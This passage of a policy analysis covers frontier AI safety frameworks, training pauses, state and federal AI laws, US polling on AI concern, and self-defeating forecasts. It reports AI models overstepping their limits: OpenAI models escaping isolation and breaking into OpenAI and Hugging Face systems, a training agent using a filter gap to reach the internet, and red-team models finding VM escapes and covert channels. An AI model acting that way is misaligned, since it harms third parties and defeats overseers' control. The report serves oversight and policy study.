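OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework and put nuclear and radiological threats in a category for further research. It also added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must stay more protective than the rival. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of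 OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do in each case. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, which the board may reverse.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026, and neither pause began with a scheduled test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, it attributed the first pause to preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber ability, and to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during a cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack.

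OpenAI paused only part of its training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models headed for release and paused its largest planned training run for longer. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work.

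On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. The same announcement covered the safeguards that such a model requires and the plans for its release. Under the 2025 framework, the obligation to halt ends when OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges suitable. The threshold required the company to do more before it continued, but did not limit how capable its models could become.

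The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system by attacking it again.

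Eight days after the incident, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Training resumed on 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment* later described how OpenAI rebuilt the environment offline and used its strongest models to attack it. Among other things, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

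OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organizes safeguards into three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Earlier frameworks had concentrated on public release, although staff may use a model for months before customers do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central order can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. This limits the damage once someone knows of a problem, but how soon anyone notices depends on the monitoring.

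### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has revised its framework more regularly. The company's *Frontier Safety* lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, so the gap between versions has shrunk from almost nine months to about seven.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer takes further measures. The first version set these levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the second version added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version with more areas of risk and a refined assessment process. Version 3.1 added another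 type of capability level and a stricter security standard.

Google DeepMind's obligations when a model reaches a level are less definite than OpenAI's halt. The company promises to prepare plans for reducing the risk and to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the latest version an improvement overall but finds its new section on governance thin. The company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 announcement of the second version that choosing the right thresholds will require input from society at large, including governments.

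### Learning from experience or loosening under pressure

Developers usually present their revisions as lessons learned. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its safety framework as a way to keep what had worked and repair what had not. Critics see companies relaxing promises as they become burdensome. Both happen, and to tell them apart it helps to ask whether the revision changed how the company measures danger or what it must do about it, and whether a model was close to the old limit at the time.

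OpenAI's new definition of Critical cyber ability is good evidence of learning. The company made the threshold easier to reach in April 2025, when by its own account none of its models had Critical ability in any area, and Astra met it 16 months later. The 2023 wording required success against all software, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of it. Giving up capability tests on safeguarded models also looks like a better method, because a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer a cleverer attacker.

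Anthropic's longer testing interval is harder to classify. Rushed elicitation produces misleadingly low scores, so the company had a real reason to extend it. But it had missed the deadline by three days, and the extension added three months, long enough for models to improve considerably.

Anthropic's removal of the entry-level threshold looks worse, because the company was finding it difficult to show that its newest model was below that threshold. However, the new threshold measures the speed-up of research directly, which addresses METR's objection to the old one. Anthropic also did not set the new threshold too high to be reached, as its November warning to investors showed. Anthropic concedes in its July policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but the policy currently has none for automated research.

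The clearest case of loosening is Anthropic's withdrawal of its unconditional promise, which changed what the company must do but not how it measures anything. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competitive pressure it expected rather than to experience.

Whether the change made anyone less safe depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments, so readers who took it for a binding promise had misunderstood it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.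 It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

That worry is reasonable, since OpenAI's framework already has a clause on rivals. If each company's safeguards depend on what the others do, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them, even if every company wants to stay a little safer than the worst. Only a rule that applies to all of them can prevent this, so Anthropic argues that third parties should decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough.

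### What the law requires

Most of the laws passed so far leave that judgement to the developer. They require it to publish a safety framework and to report when something goes wrong.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both and shows how the duties to update work in practice. OpenAI assesses at least once every 12 months whether the framework is still adequate, and it publishes material changes within 30 days, with reasons. For models covered by the EU rules, it must update its report on a model whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further training has changed what the model can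 do. Even without such grounds, it decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

The six-monthly check has exceptions. OpenAI needn't update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception is sensible because the new model will need its own report, but it means the old model's report can stay out of date while that model remains in use.

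These laws cover some risks that OpenAI's own framework leaves out. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. In this case, the law has limited how far a company can narrow its commitments by revising its own framework.

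Coverage of unreleased models is weaker. OpenAI applies the document to models deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The incidents that led to both of OpenAI's pauses happened during testing or training.

Other states are adding stricter requirements. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is small for companies of that size. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first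 state law to require large frontier developers to have independent auditors check each year whether they follow their own rules, beginning in 2028.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one of the three that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to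 start.

OpenAI has urged governments to make policy "openly and repeatedly", agreeing on basic safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. The company has an obvious interest in rules that start out modest. But lawmakers can't expect evaluations they write into a statute today to work in three years, so the rules need a procedure for revision however strict they are at first.

### Updates to the International AI Safety Report

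Legislators and regulators also need current evidence. The most authoritative summary of it, the International AI Safety Report, first came out in January 2025. By that autumn, Bengio and colleagues had concluded that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, so they began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions.

Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from about 10% to about 25%. A minister who relied on the report's January edition in September would have far underestimated both.

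Updates reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the third edition appears a year after the second, the newest evidence in the second will be about 14 months old by then. At METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time, time horizons grow almost tenfold in 14 months. With a thorough update halfway through the year, the newest evidence available would never be more than about eight months old, and time horizons would grow less than fourfold in that time. The update would have to be narrower than a full edition, because reviewing every risk with experts from 30 countries takes time.

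### Deadlines compared with model releases

Anthropic's releases give a rough standard for judging these deadlines. In 2026 it introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 by June, Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. That is about one new model every ten weeks, not counting smaller releases. The table shows how many models would arrive within each period if that rate continued.

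| Rule | Time allowed | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, New York | 72 hours | none |
| Incident report, California | 15 days | none |
| Anthropic's analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days from its own determination | none or one |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | one to three |
| OpenAI's check of model reports for the EU | 6 months | two or three |
| OpenAI's assessment of its legal framework | 12 months | about five |
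| First audits in Illinois, counted from the law's signing in July 2026 | at least 17 months | seven or more |
| Most measures of the proposed SAFE AI Act | 18 months after passage | seven or eight |

Incident reports are fast enough, provided that somebody detects the incident. Risk Reports are borderline, because a new model can make one out of date before the next appears. The separate analyses will then cover the new model only if Anthropic recognises that it is significantly more capable or more dangerous.

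A yearly audit of a company's procedures is less outdated than the table suggests, because whether the company tests every checkpoint, protects its weights and investigates staff complaints does not change with each model. A yearly audit of the models would be nearly useless as a warning, because the company would probably have moved on to another model by the time the auditors published their findings.

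SB 53 can stay current without amendment because it refers to a framework that the developer updates. But a developer that loosens its framework also loosens what the law requires of it, subject to minimum requirements such as the definition of a catastrophe. A legislature can prevent this by writing thresholds into the statute, though it may choose the wrong ones. The MONITOR Act would partly avoid this dilemma by requiring approval before release, because a regulator could change its tests without a new law and developers could not change them. The regulator would need staff and access good enough to judge a new model every few weeks, from several companies at once.

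Safety frameworks and laws have been slowest to cover models before release. The main legal duties still begin when a model is deployed to the public, although developers already rely on their strongest models internally. OpenAI's new review of models before staff use them and the embedded assessors both address this, but they are only weeks old and voluntary, so OpenAI could quickly withdraw either one.

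## Public concern: how it is measured and how it alters what is being forecast

Legislators are more likely to tighten rules on AI if voters are worried about it, and new rules can slow the progress that forecasters are trying to predict. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, but their questions measured several different things, all of which headlines tend to call concern.

Concern is how worried people say they are. Salience is how much they think about AI compared with other subjects, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Perceived likelihood is how probable people think a particular harm is, and policy support is whether they would back a given policy. A voter might tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI, yet rarely think about it, put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and still support compulsory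 inspections.

Concern about a threat can easily be mistaken for a belief that the threat is likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% "believe there is a risk". But Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, not how likely they thought the threat was. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, and the word "potentially" covers almost any probability.

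People can be concerned about AI without supporting a ban. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

### Pew's yearly question

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the results from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). For the latest round, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026.

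| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned people per excited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |

The ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one to more than five to one. Most of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The concerned share has hardly changed since. It was 52% at both the start and the end of a three-year period in which models' time horizons grew more than 300-fold, if they doubled at the rate METR estimated in January 2026.

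Worry may have grown even though the line is flat, because the question has only three answers. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times. The ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by a small number. If 10% of Americans had been more excited in 2026 instead of 9%, the ratio would have been 5.2 instead of 5.8. Roser also points out that Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, with a short definition and a reference to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

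While the total stayed steady, concern also moved in opposite directions by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

### What the wording changes

Other pollsters ask about AI's effects on society or the speed of its development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) describes a poll that Reuters ran with the polling firm Ipsos. The table lists both alongside Pew's survey and Quinnipiac's March poll.

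| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI in one's day-to-day life | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Increased use in daily life | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Impact on society | 39% negative | 11% positive |
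| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Speed of development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |

Roser compared five surveys to find out how much the wording matters. When a pollster offers a middle answer, many people choose it, and most of them seem to be people who would otherwise have given the positive answer. In surveys by Pew and Gallup, which both offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's survey. The negative share was almost the same in Pew's survey as in Quinnipiac's, but it was lower, at 39%, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where half the respondents were unsure or did not answer.

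In all five surveys, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. That result holds across different question wordings, but a headline such as "most Americans are worried" depends on which answers the pollster offered.

Roser used only surveys that choose respondents at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% did. His rule excludes the polling firm YouGov, whose respondents sign up to take surveys, but YouGov's results for AI do not look unusual. In a spring survey of 1,099 citizens, YouGov (2026) let people tick every feeling that applied to them, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

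Wording matters more when the subject is policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in development until safety is proven. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development in September 2026, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The surveys were about a year apart, but the most likely reason for the difference is that people who want a slowdown will accept a pause if offered nothing milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people.

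Differences like these make it unsafe to build a trend from different pollsters' results. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. The apparent fall in alarm over a summer of unusually loud warnings may be due entirely to differences between the panels and the questions.

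### The new partisan gap

Until recently, AI was not a partisan subject in the United States. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points from 2023, leaving the two parties about level. By June 2026, according to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

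The autumn polls show wider partisan gaps. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

The partisan gap may have widened over the summer. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's September figure was almost the same for Democrats but 14 points lower for Republicans. Republicans may have followed President Trump, who argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. The two polls also used different panels, so a repeat of either one would be better evidence.

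The parties still agree on some goals. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China. A law might therefore win support from both parties if voters saw it as protecting human control, but lose Republican support if its opponents presented it as helping China.

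### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than most other people. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports that in a Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew surveyed 37 countries a year later. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that awareness of AI is growing, that concern is growing in some places, and that concern is more widespread in high-income countries.

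South Korea is a rich country with advanced technology, so neither wealth nor exposure to AI can fully explain the pattern. Survey results are also harder to compare across languages, because the word for "concerned" may be stronger in one language than in another. Changes within a country are easier to interpret than differences between countries. For anyone forecasting whether governments will coordinate a slowdown, American polls are a poor guide to the pressure on other governments.

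### What moves concern

Concern as measured by Pew's question jumped in 2023 but has not climbed steeply since, so it has not kept pace with AI capabilities. The jump came soon after many people first used a chatbot and the press began to cover AI heavily. Pew's yearly totals can't separate the effects of the technology, people's own experience of it, and the press coverage.

Incidents seem to have affected public concern less than one might expect. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. Over the following six months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. In September, Quinnipiac's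 figure was 53%. A break-in at a technology company does not obviously affect anyone's daily life, so a question about catastrophe might have shown a larger change.

The share of respondents who answered the Reuters/Ipsos question about society negatively rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of three points, which makes the margin on the difference between them about four points, so the rise could easily be chance.

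Worry about jobs has grown more clearly. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found an increase from 73% to 79% in one year. In both surveys the increase among the youngest adults was 12 or 13 points, and their general concern also rose the most in Pew's data. But among Americans aged 50 to 64, general concern fell from 56% to 47% over the same two years, even though they too became more likely to expect job losses. If expected job losses drove concern in every age group, concern should have risen in this one as well. Disliking AI for other reasons may also make people more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs.

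It is unclear whether using AI makes people less worried about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. In May, CBS News (2026) found younger Americans somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that their greater familiarity with AI might be the reason. Both patterns could occur if people who like AI use it more, but using it more does little to change anyone's mind.

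Much of the concern has little to do with the risks that safety frameworks cover. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) trend data, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in under a year. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest worry, 24% named blackouts, and 21% named job losses. A politician who responded to these voters might restrict data centres without changing how frontier models are tested. That could still slow AI development by limiting computing power.

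To separate the causes, researchers would need either to interview the same people repeatedly and record what each used, read and experienced in between, or to show a news story to a random half of a sample. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC have standing panels that would allow this, but most published polls are snapshots. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and relies on two recurring YouGov surveys, one about whether workers fear automation of their own jobs and one about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

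### Does AI fit the issue-attention cycle?

Public attention to a problem may fade even if concern stays high. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as they become discouraged, threatened by the cost or bored. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, although the laws and agencies created at the peak often survive.

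Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer much from it, if the arrangements that caused it also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. AI arguably meets the first condition so far. It meets the second, since many people use it and some very large companies profit from it, but not the third, because developers release a new model every few weeks and some of them do things that make the news.

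The history also fits Downs's stages badly. Alarm rose in 2023, as in his second stage, but without the optimism he described. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Concern also did not fall back after 2023, at least on Pew's question. Gallup's data look more like a cycle, since attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened again in 2026.

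This test is unfair, however, because Downs was writing about attention and most of these polls measure concern. People can stop thinking about a problem and still say they are worried when a pollster brings it up. The closest these polls come to measuring attention is a Reuters/Ipsos question from September, when 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. That is a high figure, but one poll can't show whether attention is rising or falling. If Downs's cycle applies, the same question should give a much lower figure in a year or two, even if Pew's 52% has not changed. Dramatic incidents could also restart the cycle several times.

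### The gap between insiders and the public

How much people worry about AI depends partly on what they expect it to be able to do. Anthropic put the same questions to its own staff and to US adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

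The disagreement is therefore mainly about the rate of progress. Anthropic's staff can see how quickly unreleased models improve. But many of them presumably joined an AI company because they expected rapid progress, and they benefit financially if others expect it too. Still, Todd's comparison of past forecasts found that company leaders were more accurate than the public, which is some evidence for the staff's view.

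If the staff are right, today's polls measure how people react to a slower future than the one coming. Concern could rise sharply once the public expects faster progress, and a forecaster who assumed it would stay at 52% would underestimate the chance of a political response. But the public has already seen three years of rapid progress without becoming more concerned on Pew's measure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after Anthropic's survey, and repeating the survey would show whether a result like that changes what people expect.

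### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slowdown within nine hours on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that developers must slow the improvement of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though progress "will still seem fast". One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

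*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposal for frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to this. The proposal also called for the US and other democratic governments to help the companies coordinate and to try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing development too.

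Others opposed slowing down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, as advising, "Run as fast as you can." Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles, and note that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time. None wants to do so alone, so the companies' proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, on government.

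It is hard to say whether public concern contributed to these calls. Amodei's argument is about the speed of progress, and OpenAI's two pauses followed test results and incidents, not polls. It is at least as plausible that the calls influenced public concern, because the late-September polls came after two weeks of headlines in which the people building AI said it was moving too fast.

Majorities now support action on AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Yet Congress has not passed a law of this kind. One likely reason is that neither party gains much from the issue, since 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans. Respondents also give up nothing by expressing support,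 and few pollsters have asked whether they would accept a slower economy, or a longer wait for a medical treatment, in return for safer AI.

The level of public concern is therefore a weak guide to whether a slowdown will happen. The issue's salience, agreement between the parties and the willingness of a few executives to slow down probably matter more.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a respected group announces a 60% chance that AI will escape human control by the end of 2028. The announcement frightens legislators, who impose a slowdown, and 2028 ends without disaster. The forecast looks wrong, and the group gets a worse Brier score than someone who had said 10%. But the group may have been right about the risk without a slowdown.

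The sociologist Robert Merton described this problem in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), arguing that making a prediction public can change the events it describes. His example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become more and more concentrated while the masses grew poorer. Socialist preaching based on that prediction helped workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted. Merton later called this a "suicidal prophecy", and it is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. It is the opposite of his better-known self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a rumour that a bank is failing causes the run that ruins it.

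A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction. Let q be the chance that a forecast leads to a slowdown, and suppose that the disaster has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The true probability is then

P = 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q

If a more alarming forecast makes a slowdown more likely, q depends on the number the forecaster announces. In the simplest case, q equals that number. Announcing 60% then makes the true probability 30%, and announcing 30% makes it 45%, but announcing 40% makes it 40%, so that forecast is self-consistent. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists as long as people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

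Governments often respond to forecasts abruptly rather than gradually. If an event has a 10% chance of happening when the government acts and a 60% chance when it doesn't, and the government acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, then any forecast of at least 50% makes the true probability 10%. Any lower forecast leaves it at 60%, so no published forecast can be correct.

The reaction can also make an alarming forecast come true sooner. A government told that superintelligence is two years away may try to build it before its rivals do, and investors may fund the computing. Trump's argument about China shows that some leaders respond to rapid progress this way. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate which reaction is more likely and how strong it will be.

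### Conditional forecasts and how to grade them

Many forecasters avoid the problem by stating their assumptions, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown. In the thought experiment, the group would give a 60% chance of disaster by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Readers could heed that warning without making the forecast false.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown is harder to grade, because nobody can score it if a slowdown happens. A group could publish alarming forecasts of this kind for years and attribute each year without a disaster to some new law. To prevent this, the group should also state how likely a slowdown is and what it expects if one occurs. With the numbers above, it would give a 40% chance of a slowdown, a 10% chance of disaster with one and a 60% chance without. If the slowdown comes and the disaster does not, the group scores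 0.36 for its slowdown forecast and 0.01 for its 10% disaster forecast, but the 60% forecast still can't be scored.

Publishing many conditional forecasts helps less than usual, because a single slowdown could void all of them at once. Forecasts that can be checked early are therefore especially valuable. A group that expects disaster in 2028 should say what its view implies about models in the next six months, before governments have had much time to react.

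The condition also needs a checkable definition. A forecaster who had assumed "no slowdown" would have to decide whether OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 counted, and would be tempted to count them only if the forecast was going badly. A usable definition of a slowdown might be that the three leading developers cut their spending on training by half for at least six months, as determined by a named judge.

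Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about what a slowdown would achieve. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. When it is fast, governments impose a slowdown 80% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 60% with the slowdown and 90% without. When it is slow, they impose one 20% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 10% with the slowdown and 20% without. The slowdown reduces the danger in both cases. Yet an accurate forecaster would give a 50% chance of disaster if there is a slowdown and 34% if there isn't, because governments mostly slow development when it is already dangerous. Someone comparing those two numbers would wrongly conclude that slowdowns cause disasters. To learn whether a slowdown helps, a reader needs the forecaster's estimate of its effect with everything else held the same. No outcome can fully check that estimate, because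 only one of the two futures happens.

Some forecasts can remain valid through a slowdown if they are tied to something other than a date. A forecaster could predict the time horizon of the first model trained with 10^27 operations instead of the best time horizon in December 2028. If governments limited computing, the prediction could still be checked, but later. It would be less useful to a minister who needs to know how many years are left, and it could still fail if a slowdown also reduced research into better methods.

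## Whether to act before the evidence is complete

A forecaster can tell a government what to expect if it does nothing, but the government usually has to decide before anyone can check the forecast. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

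The problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of his dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then companies and their customers rely on the technology, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

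Collingridge was mainly concerned that waiting makes control harder. Bengio and colleagues are also concerned about the damage done during the wait, which can be severe even if the technology stays easy to regulate.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technologies, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, would make this impossible. They cleaned up cars, for example, but only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Control has worked best where the way a technology does harm was already familiar, as with air pollutants, or where a few competent operators could build in precautions, as in aviation. It has been harder for newly discovered kinds of harm, for risks that depend on how people respond, and for broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI has all three features to some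 degree. The article also counts late control as a success only where the delay does not lead to a sudden collapse or irreversible change.

### The argument for acting early

The argument for acting early combines four claims: evidence of serious harm may not appear until the harm occurs, AI may improve faster than governments can make rules, some harms are irreversible, and governments can reverse early measures that turn out to be unnecessary. Each claim faces a serious objection.

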